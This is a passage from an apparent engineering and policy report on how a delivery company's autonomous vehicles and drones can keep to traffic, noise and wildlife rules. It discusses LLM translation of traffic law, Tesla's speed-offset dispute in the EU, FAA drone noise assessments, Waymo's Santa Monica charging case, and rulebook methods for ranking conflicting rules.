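Researchers have formalised only parts of traffic law. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) wrote that nobody had yet produced a consistent set of machine-readable traffic rules for even one domain of driving. They wrote one for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic and tested it on a public dataset. In *TR2MTL*, Manas and colleagues list the other subjects that researchers had formalised by hand by 2024: motorways, safe distance, intersections with and without signals, and overtaking. These rules came mostly from the German traffic code and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Manas and colleagues say that most teams start with a subset of the rules because formalising them is laborious.

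Aviation has made no more progress, which matters for the company's drones. Sogokon and colleagues describe an attempt by Webster and colleagues to show that the control system of an unmanned aircraft followed Britain's Rules of the Air. The team formalised three passages of the rules, which run to some 15,000 words. Under these passages, two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right, aircraft near an aerodrome must make all turns to the left unless the pilot has other instructions, and no aircraft may taxi without permission. The team then used a model checker, a program that searches a model's possible behaviours for one that breaks a rule. The result applies to the real aircraft only if the model resembles it closely enough.

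As a rule set grows, it may come to include rules that are sensible separately but impossible to obey together. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) suggests turning each rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks attached, and running several in parallel to find rules that conflict. Deciding which rule should take priority is a separate problem.

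### Translation by language models

Translating rules by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. The first translators parsed restricted forms of English. Large language models are now the most common approach, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), and they outperform earlier neural translators on shared benchmarks. *TR2MTL* applied them to traffic law and, with GPT-4 reasoning step by step, translated 72.91 per cent of rules correctly, according to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025).

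Zin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate their twenty white-line rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and checked every result by hand. They compared three methods. In two, the model was given nineteen worked examples, with the rules either in ordinary language or in a simplified, more regular English. In the third, it was given no examples but had to identify who was doing what and describe the road scene in words before writing the logic. The third method got 15 rules right (75 per cent), against 12 for ordinary language and 11 for simplified English. With only twenty rules, the one-rule difference between ordinary language and simplified English may not mean much.

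The kinds of error are more informative than the totals. One translation turned "straight ahead or turning left" into "straight ahead and turning left", which no lane marking would satisfy. All three methods failed on a rule against starting to overtake when the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, because they missed the link between the narrow lane and the ban. "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent prohibition, partly because Prolog has no built-in notion of time. The model captured many exceptions correctly but did not consistently establish which rule takes precedence when rules conflict.

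Models newer than GPT-4.1 are much stronger and would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But for vague rules, the model wrote predicates such as "safe distance" with no figure attached, and even a better model can't find a figure that the text doesn't contain. It can only propose one, which again raises the question of who may choose the figure, now with a language model as another candidate.

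The company should have the rules translated by more than one method and send the differences to a lawyer. In the experiment by Zin and colleagues, at least one of the three methods was right on 17 of the 20 rules. No method was right on the other three, so the lawyer should also read the translations on which the methods agree.

### Keeping to the limit when traffic does not

So far the aim has been to obey the speed limit. Many drivers don't, and some want a machine that behaves as they do. A columnist at Electrek, which covers electric vehicles, argued that nobody wants a robot driving at exactly 50 while the traffic around it moves at 60. A slow vehicle encourages tailgating and impatient overtaking. Another argument is that drivers who find a system annoying will switch it off and lose whatever safety it offered.

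Tesla built its software for such drivers. In the United States it offers five profiles, which Just Auto describes as running from Sloth, which stays under the limit, through Chill, Standard and Hurry to Mad Max, which exceeds it most aggressively. Until October 2025, drivers could set how far over the limit the car would go, but version 14 of the software replaced that setting with the profiles. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* recounts that the Electrek columnist, who had liked choosing the number, was later fined after the car reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone in Standard mode. In the case that gave the article its title, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone and told the driver he was still legally responsible. American drivers are thus legally responsible for a speed they can no longer cap in advance, although they can take over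 at any moment. Magid reports in *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* that federal regulators are looking into Mad Max.

European drivers got two other functions. Contextual Max Speed adjusts the car's speed to the flow of traffic, and Speed Offset lets the driver choose what percentage above the limit the car may go, originally up to 50%. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved the system in April 2026. On 30 April the Swedish Transport Administration urged the EU committee that decides on vehicle approvals to vote against it unless Tesla removed the ability to speed. The agency wrote that letting automated systems exceed limits systematically "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits" of automation, as quoted in Basenor's *Sweden Blocks Tesla FSD EU Rollout Over Speed Limit Feature*.

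The word "systematically" matters because a manufacturer that programs its cars to drift up to 58 with the traffic makes that decision for every car it has sold, while a person who does the same makes it for one car on one road. The manufacturer's cars then become part of the traffic that others match. If enough vehicles match their neighbours' speed, the posted limit no longer influences anybody.

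Tesla responds that the human driver is ultimately in control and can take over, according to InsideEVs. The Danish road authority likewise held that drivers are fully responsible for their speed, and an Estonian official gave the same reason for approving the system despite worries about speeding. Holding the driver responsible settles who pays the fine, but a regulator still has to decide whether to approve a function whose main use is to break the law. The argument also doesn't apply to a van with nobody in it.

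The dispute has moved towards a compromise. After the German transport ministry reached an agreement with Tesla, the RDW announced on 3 November that it had approved a lower maximum offset of 10 per cent, which returns to zero each time the car starts. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) quotes the RDW's justification that the car may depart from the limit where safety and the flow of traffic require it. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, had called on the Commission and the member states to reject both speed functions, in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026). It also objects, in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, that the committee meets in private, although its vote would in effect set policy for all assisted driving.

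The committee may vote on 15 December, and approval needs 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. Germany is in favour, but France won't authorise the system as it stands, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed Tesla must make further changes first.

A cap of 10 per cent is also looser than it sounds. It replaces L in the formula with 1.1 × L, so a car doing 54 km/h in a 50 zone calculates a margin of +1 km/h when its legal margin is −4 km/h. The cap applies to the limit the car has recognised. If the car mistakes a 30 zone for a 50 zone, as one with the misreadings found in Belgium might, a 10 per cent offset permits 55 km/h, which is 83 per cent over the true limit.

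The evidence doesn't show that matching traffic is safer. TechCentral.ie repeats a Dutch statement that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents", but that figure covers all driving with the system, whether or not the driver had set an offset. The case for strict compliance is stronger for the company's van than for a private car, because the van has no impatient driver to switch the system off and the company can choose routes where a vehicle travelling at the limit won't hold up traffic. If a limit is too low for the road, the council can raise it for everybody.

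### Intelligent Speed Assistance

Since July 2024, EU law has required every new car sold in the EU to have a milder device, Intelligent Speed Assistance, which responds when the speed on the speedometer exceeds the perceived limit. Manufacturers may choose whether the car sounds or vibrates a warning, pushes back against the driver's foot through the accelerator pedal, or gently reduces its own speed. The driver can override all of these by pressing harder on the pedal, and can switch the device off until the next time the car starts.

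Using the speedometer reading makes the system somewhat cautious, because European rules forbid speedometers to show less than the true speed and most show slightly more. A car whose speedometer reads 3 km/h high will warn its driver at a true 48 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The speed limit the system perceives has no such safety margin and can be too high or too low. The override partly makes up for this, because a driver who sees that the device has read the limit for lorries can override it and keep going.

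The delivery company's driverless machines can use only the form that limits speed, because there is no driver to hear a warning. This is a simple case of runtime enforcement, in which a separate component blocks or changes actions that would break a rule. There is also no driver to notice a misread sign, so the company has to provide the correction itself, for instance through an operator who can compare the camera image with the map. A pavement robot that uses a limit of 4 km/h when the real limit is 6 merely arrives late. It is more important for the operator to catch the opposite mistake outside the school, where the robot would exceed the limit.

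## Setting limits on noise and environmental damage

Noise limits are cumulative, so checking one flight at a time can't enforce them. Speed limits are different, because a van driving at 49 km/h in a 50 zone is legal however many other vans are on the road. Damage to nature can also build up. A bird that a drone frightens off its eggs once will probably come back, but one frightened off twenty times a day may lose the brood.

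To limit noise, the delivery company needs a way to add up events of different loudness, some by day and some by night. Acousticians developed one long before drone deliveries began. The company also needs to know how much noise each place has already had, which mostly requires someone to keep records.

### Decibels, SEL and DNL

Decibels (dB) measure sound on a logarithmic scale that starts near the faintest sound a person can hear. Adding 10 dB multiplies the sound energy by ten, and adding 3 dB roughly doubles it, so two drones at 60 dB each make about 63 dB together. Drone noise figures are usually A-weighted, meaning they count mid-range frequencies more heavily because human hearing is most sensitive there.

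The noise of a delivery rises and falls as the drone arrives, hovers and leaves. The sound exposure level (SEL) expresses all the sound energy of one event as if the event had lasted one second, so a long event has a higher SEL than a short one with the same peak. According to *Biological Resources and Agency Consultation*, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) filing on deliveries by Amazon's MK30 drone in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, someone 75 feet (23 metres) from the delivery point hears about 69 dB at the loudest moment, and the delivery lasts about 49 seconds. A steady 69 dB for 49 seconds would have an SEL of 86 dB. The formulas in *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), a report by the consultancy ESA, give the same result for that distance.

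The highest sound exposure level (SEL) in the Baton Rouge filing is 92.1 dB, at 25 feet from a delivery. SEL combines the sound of the whole delivery into one figure, and the loudest moment is probably nearer 75 dB. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, mistook the SEL for the level at that moment. The FAA makes this mistake easy by comparing the 92.1 dB with a diesel truck heard from 50 feet, at 80 to 90 dB, which is a level at one moment. A truck idling at 85 dB for a minute would have an SEL of about 103 dB.

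The day-night average sound level (DNL) spreads the energy of all the events in 24 hours evenly over the day and counts each event between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. as ten. If every event has the same SEL, the formula is:

DNL = SEL + 10 log10(day events + 10 × night events) − 49.4

The 49.4 is 10 log10(86,400), where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment, Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026), a nationwide review of drone delivery, measures noise by DNL averaged over a year. California uses a variant that also counts each flight between 7 and 10 p.m. as three.

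### A flight budget for each address

Under FAA policy, extra aircraft noise at homes, schools and similar places can be "significant" only where the total reaches DNL 65. Amazon's figures show how many deliveries that takes. For a point 25 feet away, with daytime deliveries only:

65 = 92.1 + 10 log10(N) − 49.4

10 log10(N) = 22.3

N ≈ 170

At night, 17 deliveries are enough to reach DNL 65. A drone cruising overhead at 200 feet has an SEL of only 63.7 dB, so it would take about 117,000 passes a day, more than one a second, to reach the same level. For this aircraft, the noise limit therefore matters near delivery points and around the hub where the drones take off and land.

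A hundred and seventy deliveries between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. is about one every five minutes, each lasting most of a minute. Few neighbours would put up with that, so the company should set itself a lower limit. The table, calculated with ESA's formulas, shows how many daytime deliveries a day would bring a place to DNL 65 and to two stricter targets. At night, a tenth as many deliveries would reach the same levels.

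| Distance from the delivery point | SEL of one delivery | Deliveries to reach DNL 65 | DNL 55 | DNL 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 feet | 92.1 dB | 170 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 50 feet | 88.2 dB | 420 | 42 | 4.2 |
| 100 feet | 83.5 dB | 1,220 | 122 | 12 |
| 200 feet | 78.2 dB | 4,150 | 415 | 41 |

Suppose the company chooses DNL 55 and gives every home a budget of 1 per day. A daytime delivery 25 feet away then uses 1/17 of the budget, and one 100 feet away uses 1/122. One house stands 25 feet from a neighbour's delivery point and 100 feet from the one that serves a block of flats. On a busy day, the neighbour's 6 deliveries use 0.35 of the house's budget and the flats' 40 deliveries use 0.33, for a total of 0.68. Then the neighbour orders something for 11 p.m. That delivery would use ten times as much as a daytime one, or 0.59, and take the total to 1.27. The scheduling agent has to refuse, or offer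 to bring the parcel before 10 p.m., when it would use 0.06.

The noise budget applies to everyone who hears the drone. A customer who orders six times a day has presumably accepted the noise, but the neighbors haven't. The company therefore has to keep a noise total for every home near a delivery point, including homes that have never ordered anything.

It should also track the total by day. The FAA averages noise over a year, so an operator could make 340 deliveries a day for six months and none for the other six, and still report the same DNL as one that made 170 every day. A daily budget prevents this, perhaps with a small written allowance for December.

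### Why neighbours complain below the threshold

DNL adds up sound energy, but annoyance also depends on other factors. One delivery a night at 3 a.m., 25 feet from a bedroom, has a DNL of 52.7 even with the tenfold night weighting. That is within the company's limit of 55, although the noise could wake the same person every night.

Pitch matters too. The FAA accepts that drones tend to make high-frequency noise, which people can often pick out from other sounds. Its *Noise Certification Standards* (2023), which set a noise limit for Amazon's older MK27-2 drone, add that several rotors interacting can produce distinct tones. DNL includes no adjustment for a whine. In 2017 Christian and Cabell of NASA played recordings of small drones and road vehicles to listeners, who found the drones about as annoying as vehicles 5 or 6 dB louder. The laboratory test was small, but if the company applied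 a 5 dB penalty for annoyance, the 170 daytime deliveries would fall to 54.

DroneXL reports a similar complaint from Baton Rouge, where a resident of Broadmoor, a neighbourhood near Amazon's hub, said people there heard about 20 drones an hour. If those are ten take-offs and ten landings an hour for 15 hours a day, and the house is 400 feet from the pad, ESA's formulas give a DNL of about 46, 19 dB below the FAA's threshold of 65. The distance is a guess, but the house would have to be very close to the pad for the DNL to come near the threshold.

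DNL is still worth using, because the company can't keep a noise budget without some way of adding flights together. But the company also needs quiet hours and a maximum SEL for each flight. The FAA has already set a per-flight limit, capping the MK27-2 at an SEL of 78 dB when it flies over at 250 feet. The agency extrapolated that figure from its limit for small helicopters. A program can check this kind of cap, like a speed limit, without knowing about any other drone.

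### The FAA's nationwide assessment

The FAA used to assess drone delivery one company and area at a time, and completed more than 20 of these assessments. On 28 July 2026 it signed a single assessment for the whole country. The agency found that drone delivery would have no significant environmental impact if operators keep to its noise conditions. An operator whose plan fits the assessment doesn't normally need a new one, though the FAA still consults other agencies case by case on wildlife and historic sites.

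The main condition is a threshold of 1,150 deliveries a day from one hub, averaged over the year. A hub that busy must be at least 600 feet from homes, schools, hospitals, places of worship and other noise-sensitive places. Hubs with fewer deliveries may be closer. The FAA calculates that noise falls below its limit at 156 feet from the pad for 100 deliveries a day, and at 363 feet for 500.

The figure of 1,150 deliveries a day comes from the definition of significant noise. Noise is significant if it raises the DNL by at least 1.5 dB, to 65 or more. The quietest place where a 1.5 dB rise reaches 65 already has a DNL of 63.5. Because decibels add logarithmically, raising 63.5 to 65 takes a new source with a DNL of 59.7 on its own. Drones that stay below 59.7 therefore can't have a significant impact anywhere. The FAA then took the loudest of 11 delivery drones in cruise, with an SEL of 78.4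 dB, and found that 1,150 deliveries a day along one path would produce a DNL of 59.6.

These assumptions are cautious about aircraft noise. The quietest of the 11 aircraft has an SEL of 58.5 dB and could make nearly a hundred times as many deliveries for the same DNL. The FAA lets an operator exceed 1,150 if it can show with noise data that the total noise would be no greater. Because the limit is effectively on sound energy, manufacturers have a reason to build quieter drones.

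The assessment is much less cautious about quiet places. If drones added a DNL of 59.6 to a suburb that already had 45, the total would rise by almost 15 dB, to about thirty times the sound energy. The FAA would not call this increase significant, because the total would still be below 65. For changes to air routes over wide areas, its policy treats a rise of 5 dB at such levels as "reportable", a category below significant. The FAA replies that 1,150 deliveries are highly unlikely to pass over one house, because drones' delivery areas are limited and operators must have plans for avoiding collisions. That is probably right, but the conditions would still allow that many flights over one house.

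The FAA counts each night delivery as ten in its tables, so a hub that flew only at night would reach the limit of 1,150 at 115 deliveries. Zipline, another drone company, wants to operate around the clock in Phoenix and Tucson, with up to 1,000 deliveries a day from each charging site and about 5 per cent of them at night. At full volume, 950 deliveries by day and 50 by night would count as 1,450, which is over the limit, so Zipline would have to show that its aircraft is quiet enough.

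DroneXL objects that the new procedure takes away the 30 days towns used to have to comment on a company's plans. This is true of plans that fit the national assessment, but others still get their own review. For example, the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* lists a draft for Zipline's Arizona plan that is open for comment until 9 December 2026. Residents had limited influence even under the old procedure. DroneXL reports that Amazon started deliveries in Baton Rouge on 7 July, 15 days before the comment period closed.

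The FAA received 241 written comments on the draft of the national assessment. In Autonomy Global's *Drone Delivery’s Blind Spot*, heliport specialist Rex Alexander argues that the FAA can't separate environmental review from safety as neatly as the assessment does, and that hospitals and their heliports may be at risk. A site that passes the noise calculation may therefore still be a bad place for a delivery company to put a hub.

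### What a US city may regulate

US cities can regulate where drones are based, but they have very little power over drones in flight. A drone hub must comply with state and local zoning, and the FAA says it neither chooses the sites nor approves them for land use. A city can also restrict launches and landings in its own parks, but it can't set a minimum altitude or a flight path.

A city that objects to delivery drones can send comments to the FAA, but it doesn't make the decision. In Richardson, Texas, residents complained about Amazon's drones in January 2026, and the council considered rezoning the company's drone hub. In April it dropped the idea on legal advice, and the city manager referred residents to the FAA and their members of Congress. The mayor of College Station, also in Texas, had asked the FAA in 2024 to delay an Amazon expansion over noise and zoning (Magill, 2024, *College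 Station Mayor Asks FAA to Put Brakes on Amazon Prime Air*).

Complaints had more effect than zoning did. DroneXL reported that by March, Amazon had raised the minimum altitude of outbound flights in Richardson to an average of 225 feet and sent some departures over commercial land first. In Baton Rouge, however, an Amazon spokesperson said that altitude changes need FAA approval. The two accounts are consistent if Amazon stayed within altitudes that the FAA had already approved for Richardson.

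The extra height probably reduced the noise only slightly. The FAA adjusts SEL for height by 12.5 times the logarithm of the ratio of the two altitudes. Going from 180 feet, the lowest cruising altitude in Amazon's filings, to 225 feet lowers the SEL by 1.2 dB, which reduces DNL as much as cancelling a quarter of the flights. Even doubling the altitude lowers it by less than 4 dB. Moving the route away from houses helps more, and a company can do it without new hardware.

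The delivery company's register, set in an imaginary EU town, includes a permit condition that limits flights over one street to 40 a night. A US town probably couldn't impose that limit. It might get a similar result by restricting the hub's hours when it grants planning permission, which is easier than rezoning a hub that is already open.

### Waymo's charging lots in Santa Monica

The best-documented dispute about noise from autonomous machines concerns two lots on Broadway in Santa Monica, California, where Waymo began charging its driverless taxis in November 2024. Fifty-six cars charged there around the clock while contractors cleaned and serviced them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo’s noisy Santa Monica charging stations ordered to close overnight* (2026). The cars constantly moved in and out of the bays, beeping whenever they reversed.

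Neighbours also complained of humming, flashing lights, vacuum cleaners, traffic in the alley and workers talking at night. Fox LA's *Santa Monica calls Waymo charging sites a ‘public nuisance’* describes a sworn statement in which a mother said the noise woke her five-year-old son two to four nights a week.

Waymo tried many remedies. CBS News' *Court halts overnight Waymo charging at Santa Monica Broadway lots* lists shorter working hours, quieter equipment and new trees. Hall (2026), in *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica*, adds light and sound barriers, less vacuuming at night, a different traffic flow, and software updates that made the beeps quieter and switched off the lights of charging cars. Fox LA's *Santa Monica residents, citizens group join legal fight against Waymo 'nuisance'* (2026) reports that Waymo claimed a "material decrease"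 in noise and light. The city said it had proposed further changes, short of closing the lots at night, and that Waymo had refused them.

In November 2025 the city council voted 6–0 to declare the lots a public nuisance and ordered Waymo to stop using them between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Waymo kept them open and sued the city on 17 December, arguing that its 2023 permits allowed charging at all hours. The city filed its own case a week later.

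On 27 July 2026 Judge Bradley Phillips granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial, closing the lots for those seven hours. He found that the city would probably win its nuisance claim and that the harm to residents outweighed the harm to Waymo. The City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026) stresses one of his reasons, that Waymo could still offer rides at night with cars it had charged by day. Santa Monica Lookout's *Waymo Can Operate Lots Overnight for Now* (2026) quotes him as writing that the remedies had not been "sufficiently successful to eliminate the public nuisance".

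The injunction lasted less than three weeks. On 14 August the California Court of Appeal suspended it while the judges considered Waymo's request for a longer stay. They did so before receiving the city's reply, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (2026). In September they granted the longer stay, so Waymo may use the lots at night until they decide the appeal. The order quoted in Hall's *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (2026) only suspends the injunction, though Hall writes that the court overturned it. Judge Phillips's findings stand for now, and the nuisance claim still has to go to trial.

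Waymo had argued that the sound could not be a nuisance because it was below the decibel limit in the noise regulations, but the judge disagreed. If his view is upheld on appeal, a company can comply with every numerical limit and still break the law, because nuisance depends on whether people can live comfortably next door. Engineers still need something to measure, so they could count reversing movements between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. and complaints per week, and treat a rise in either as a reason to change the operation before a court orders a change.

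The reversing beep is harder to deal with than the vacuum cleaner because it warns people behind the car. Waymo can't simply switch it off at night, since contractors work between the cars in the lots. Waymo has been talking to federal regulators about making the sound quieter. The delivery company could avoid the problem by laying out its depot so that vehicles drive in at one end of a bay and out at the other, without reversing.

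### Rules that protect animals

Because animals can't report a disturbance, rules to protect them usually set limits by distance, season or time of day. The FAA's nationwide assessment has several such rules, and some restrict route planners more than they first appear to.

| Animals | Rule for delivery drones | Effect on the route |
|---|---|---|
| Colonies of nesting or roosting birds | Stay at least 200 feet away and don't fly over them | A permanent hole in the map |
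| Bald eagles | Stay 1,000 feet from a nest until the breeding season ends or a biologist confirms that the nest is empty | The drone must go round, because it may not fly above 400 feet |
| Bats | Keep a buffer of 150 feet around roosts and a quarter of a mile around hibernation sites, with no hovering, take-off or landing inside | Some customers may be out of reach |
| Manatees | Fly at 350 feet or higher over likely habitat from June to October | Only 50 feet remain between the floor and the ceiling |

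A drone can follow these rules only if it has data on where the animals are. For eagles, the FAA has operators periodically check sites such as iNaturalist, where members of the public record sightings, so a nest that nobody has reported gets no protection. Operators must also report any collision with an animal. These reports may reveal errors in the location data, but only after an animal has been hit.

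The evidence behind the rules is thin. In its Baton Rouge filing, the FAA cites a 1990 study in which young domestic turkeys crowded together at an SEL of 100 dB, and notes that the MK30 doesn't exceed 92.1 dB. Farm turkeys are a poor guide to how bats would react. The FAA also reports that Amazon's maintenance and flight records from Tolleson, Arizona, show no collisions with wildlife in more than 8,000 deliveries. That is encouraging, but if the true rate were one collision in 2,700 deliveries, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 8,000. At 1,000 deliveries a day, that rate would mean about one collision every three days. Flight records also can't show whether a bird left its nest. Amazon has proposed to monitor for collisions and report every year, which should at least narrow the range of plausible collision rates.

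Cologne banned robot mowers at night in 2024 to protect hedgehogs, which are active after dark and tend to roll up when something approaches, leaving them exposed to the blades. In 2021, Rasmussen and colleagues tested 18 models of robot mower on dead hedgehogs and found that none could detect the animal without touching it. Some models then did serious damage and others none. The tests show the danger but don't measure what the ban achieves. However, the ban barely inconveniences owners, who can mow in the morning instead, and a mower needs only a clock and a table of sunset times to comply.

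In 2008 the US fisheries service limited ships of 65 feet or longer to 10 knots in certain zones off the East Coast, in the seasons when North Atlantic right whales are there. Conn and Silber estimated in 2013 that the limit had cut the risk of ships killing whales by 80 to 90 per cent. The rule doesn't depend on anyone seeing a whale, so it also suits autonomous ships.

Damage to nature that no such rule mentions needs the methods for unlisted side effects.

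### Several fleets and one limit

A shared limit is hardest to keep when nobody manages total use. In San Diego, drivers of electric cars say that Waymo's taxis are filling the public fast chargers. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘They come in droves’* (2026), one driver said he had waited an hour to charge and complained of finding three Waymos at a station with four spaces. The stations are open to everyone, so each taxi was entitled to charge there. Waymo says it tries to keep its cars from bunching up and moves to its own chargers as its service in a city matures.

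Waymo can count its own cars, but a company's own records don't cover its competitors' traffic. If three delivery companies serve the same street and each uses 40% of a house's noise budget, each is well within the limit, but together they exceed it by 20%. To address this, the FAA considers the flights it has already authorised in an area when a new operator applies. If the combined traffic could exceed 1,150 deliveries a day in shared airspace, it requires a more detailed analysis. This protects residents better than separate limits would, but it favours whoever applied first. The FAA also expects companies to avoid overlapping for business reasons, which seems optimistic in a suburb that all of them want to serve.

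Software agents may have the same difficulty. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, November 2026) simulated four settings with shared resources and found that the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. No town is likely to hand all its deliveries to one company's agent, but a shared ledger would be a smaller step. Before each flight, every company's scheduling agent would check the ledger to see how much of a house's budget remained and reserve its share, as airlines reserve landing slots at a busy airport. The town or the regulator would have to run the ledger, because a company running it would see where all its competitors' customers live.

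## Ranking the rules and deciding when one may be broken

One of the delivery company's robots comes up behind a parked van on a lane with no pavement. It can wait for the van to leave, cross the solid line to pass, or drive over a private lawn. Only waiting breaks no rule, but it delays the parcel. To choose, the planner needs a way to compare how bad it is to cross the line, damage the lawn or deliver late.

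### Weighted sums and strict orders

With a weighted sum, the system gives every drawback of an option a penalty and chooses the option with the lowest total. Suppose the engineers set the penalties at 5 for crossing the line, 3 for the lawn and 0.2 for each minute of delay.

| Option | Cost if the van stays 10 minutes | Cost if the van stays 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2 | 4 |
| Drive over the lawn | 3 | 3 |
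| Cross the line | 5 | 5 |

A robot stays where it is if the expected wait is ten minutes but crosses the lawn if it is twenty. It switches at fifteen minutes, when waiting counts as exactly as bad as crossing the lawn.

Under a strict ranking, the planner applies one rule at a time. Suppose engineers rank traffic law first, property second and delay third. The planner keeps only the options that do best on traffic law, then the best of those on property, and considers delay only to break a tie. Waiting breaks no traffic law and damages nothing, so a robot blocked by a van will wait until the van moves, even for days, if every way around it would break a traffic law or damage property.

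The weighted sum has the same fault as the flowerbed penalty because it lets the robot drive over somebody's lawn to save the company fifteen minutes. With these weights, the robot will also never cross the line, however long the wait, because driving over the lawn always carries a smaller penalty. Most human drivers would check for oncoming traffic and cross the line to go round the van.

The strict order doesn't take into account how large a violation is. Suppose an ambulance needs the lane, so the robot has to move. If traffic law ranks above property, the robot will flatten a whole lawn to avoid putting one wheel over the line on an empty road. With the order reversed, it will drive fifty metres on the wrong side of the road to avoid slightly damaging the grass.

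### Constraints that can give way

Engineers could try to imitate a strict ranking of rules by giving the higher rules enormous weights. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that this works only up to a point. If a collision is weighted a million times as heavily as a turn of the steering wheel, the optimisation can become numerically unstable and produce jerky or extreme steering. They preferred to make collision avoidance a constraint, so that no gain in smoothness could justify a crash.

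Sometimes no option satisfies every constraint, but the vehicle still has to do something. Gerdes and Thornton handled this with a standard device called a slack variable. A constraint holds as long as some option satisfies it, and when none does, the solver replaces it with a very high penalty. The most important constraints get the highest penalties. This brings back weights, but they only decide which constraint to break when breaking one is unavoidable.

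Gerdes and Thornton give first priority to avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, then with other vehicles, then with any other object. A car can apply this order by classifying what is in front of it, without predicting injuries. They admit that the order will sometimes give a poor result, since a minor injury may harm society less than extensive property damage. They thought the public would accept that in return for a clear priority on human life.

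They treated traffic law differently, as a cost, because human drivers do. People roll through stop signs and cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked car. In a simulation similar to the robot's problem, a car met an obstacle in its lane. When the lane boundaries were hard constraints, the car stopped and stayed there, creating a bigger obstacle for the traffic behind. When crossing the centre line had a low cost, the car overtook if nothing was coming, and it could use the hard shoulder if the view ahead was too poor to overtake. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* describes experiments with an automated vehicle on a similar road.

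Gerdes has since taken a stricter view. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, puts the duty of care to other road users first, active avoidance of harm second and the traffic code third, with convenience below all three. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* gives only one justification for breaking the law, the need to avoid a collision. One practical reason in the 2022 article is that if automated vehicles obey the code, a legislature can change how they drive by changing the code, which it can't count on with people. The later position is easier for a company with a whole fleet to defend, but it makes the exact wording of the code matter much more.

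### Rulebooks

Both methods so far require engineers to compare every rule with every other, either by price or by rank. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, removed that requirement. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and used the method on its cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with a partial order: some rules outrank others, and some pairs have no ranking at all. (Strictly it is a preorder, which also lets two rules share a rank.)

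Each rule is a function that gives 0 when the vehicle keeps the rule and a larger number for a worse violation. For a speed limit, Censi and colleagues suggest multiplying the time spent above the limit by the greatest excess. A van that does 52 km/h in a 50 zone scores 2 after one second and 7,200 after an hour, whereas the robustness margin was −2 in both cases. With this score, a car that has to speed will exceed the limit by as little and for as short a time as it can.

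Option A is at least as good as option B if, for every rule on which A does worse, A does better on some higher-ranked rule. The planner looks for an option that no other option beats. When every outcome is bad, it picks a least bad one, because Censi and colleagues do not treat any situation as impossible. Researchers call this minimum-violation planning.

Suppose the company ranks traffic law and property above delay but doesn't rank them against each other. Waiting is still better than driving on the lawn or crossing the line, because it only causes delay, which ranks below both property and traffic law. But if the ambulance arrives and waiting is no longer possible, the ranking doesn't settle the choice, because driving on the lawn is worse for property, crossing the line is worse under traffic law, and neither outranks the other.

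Censi and colleagues regard such gaps in the ranking as useful, because a specification should leave open whatever its writers don't care about. In their example, a car can pass an obstacle closely within its lane or give it more room by crossing the lane boundary. Neither path is better until someone ranks lane-keeping against clearance. The planner passed close to a stationary vehicle when they ranked lane-keeping first, and crossed the boundary when they ranked clearance first.

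A planner still has to choose an action. If the engineers don't rank the rule about the lawn against the rule about the line, the choice may depend on which option the program lists first. Developers at nuTonomy added priorities until no ambiguity remained. Xiao and colleagues, whose method Manas and colleagues describe, sort rules into classes and rank all the classes, so any two rules can be compared. Ranking rules this way is fine for details such as clearance, but if a regulator doesn't rank property law against traffic law, the manufacturer in effect decides whether the vehicle drives on the lawn.

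The weighted sum and the strict order are both special cases of a rulebook. Rules that share a rank can be combined with weights, and a rulebook that ranks every rule above or below every other is a strict order. The company could therefore rank collision avoidance above all other rules and use weights for comfort and delay at the bottom, where a wrong weight does little damage.

The number of rules also makes ranking difficult. The rulebooks in nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare cases such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200. That makes 19,900 pairs to rank, so they proposed about a dozen priority groups instead. They could guarantee that a new rule would leave every earlier preference intact only if it had the lowest priority. If a town passes a noise ordinance and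 the company ranks it above delay, engineers have to recheck earlier decisions.

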